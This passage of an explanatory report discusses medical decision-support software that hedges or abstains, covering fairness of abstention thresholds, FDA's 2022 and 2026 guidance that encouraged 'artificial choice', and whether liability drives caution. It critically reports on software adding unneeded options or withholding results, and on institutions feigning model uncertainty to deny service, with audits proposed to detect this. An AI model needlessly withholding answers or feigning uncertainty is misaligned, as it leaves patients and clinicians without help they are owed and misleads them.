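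Setting a lower threshold for the group with less coverage, as a remedy, could itself be direct discrimination because it explicitly treats groups differently. An institution could also feign uncertainty to deny people a service, and *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes audits that would detect this.

### FDA rules and liability

US rules on decision-support software used to encourage a form of hedging. FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option to qualify for the exemption from device regulation described earlier, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. A program that recommended one drug did not qualify, even if clinical guidelines supported only that drug. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that critics accused the agency of forcing developers to build "artificial choice" into their products.

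An unnecessary second option is a smaller fault than no answer, but it still leaves the doctor to make a choice the software could have made. In the image-labelling experiments described earlier, extra options sometimes made people less accurate on easy cases.

In its January 2026 revision, FDA relaxed the rule by choosing not to enforce it against software that gives a single "clinically appropriate" recommendation. It has not changed its reading of the law, as Covington points out, so this software is still technically a regulated device. FDA also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A developer who is unsure whether a second treatment might also be appropriate still has a legal reason to list both.

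The old rule affected only developers who wanted to avoid FDA review. IDx-DR went through review in 2018 and can give a single result. It is unclear how many other developers added options just to qualify for the exemption, because the legal commentaries explain the rule but don't measure its effect on products.

The FDA guidance determines which products need review, but it doesn't determine who pays when a patient is harmed. Liability for that harm could plausibly make developers more cautious, because a wrong result is easier to trace to the software than the harm from a delay, as with the autism device.

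This is a reason to expect liability to increase hedging, but it is not evidence that it does. Brant and colleagues attribute the Indian programme's strict quality cut-off to the need for accurate diagnoses and do not mention lawsuits. Developers also face pressure to abstain less, since a clinic may stop paying for software that gives no result for a quarter of its patients. A better test would compare how often the same product abstains before and after a change in liability law, or in countries with different laws.
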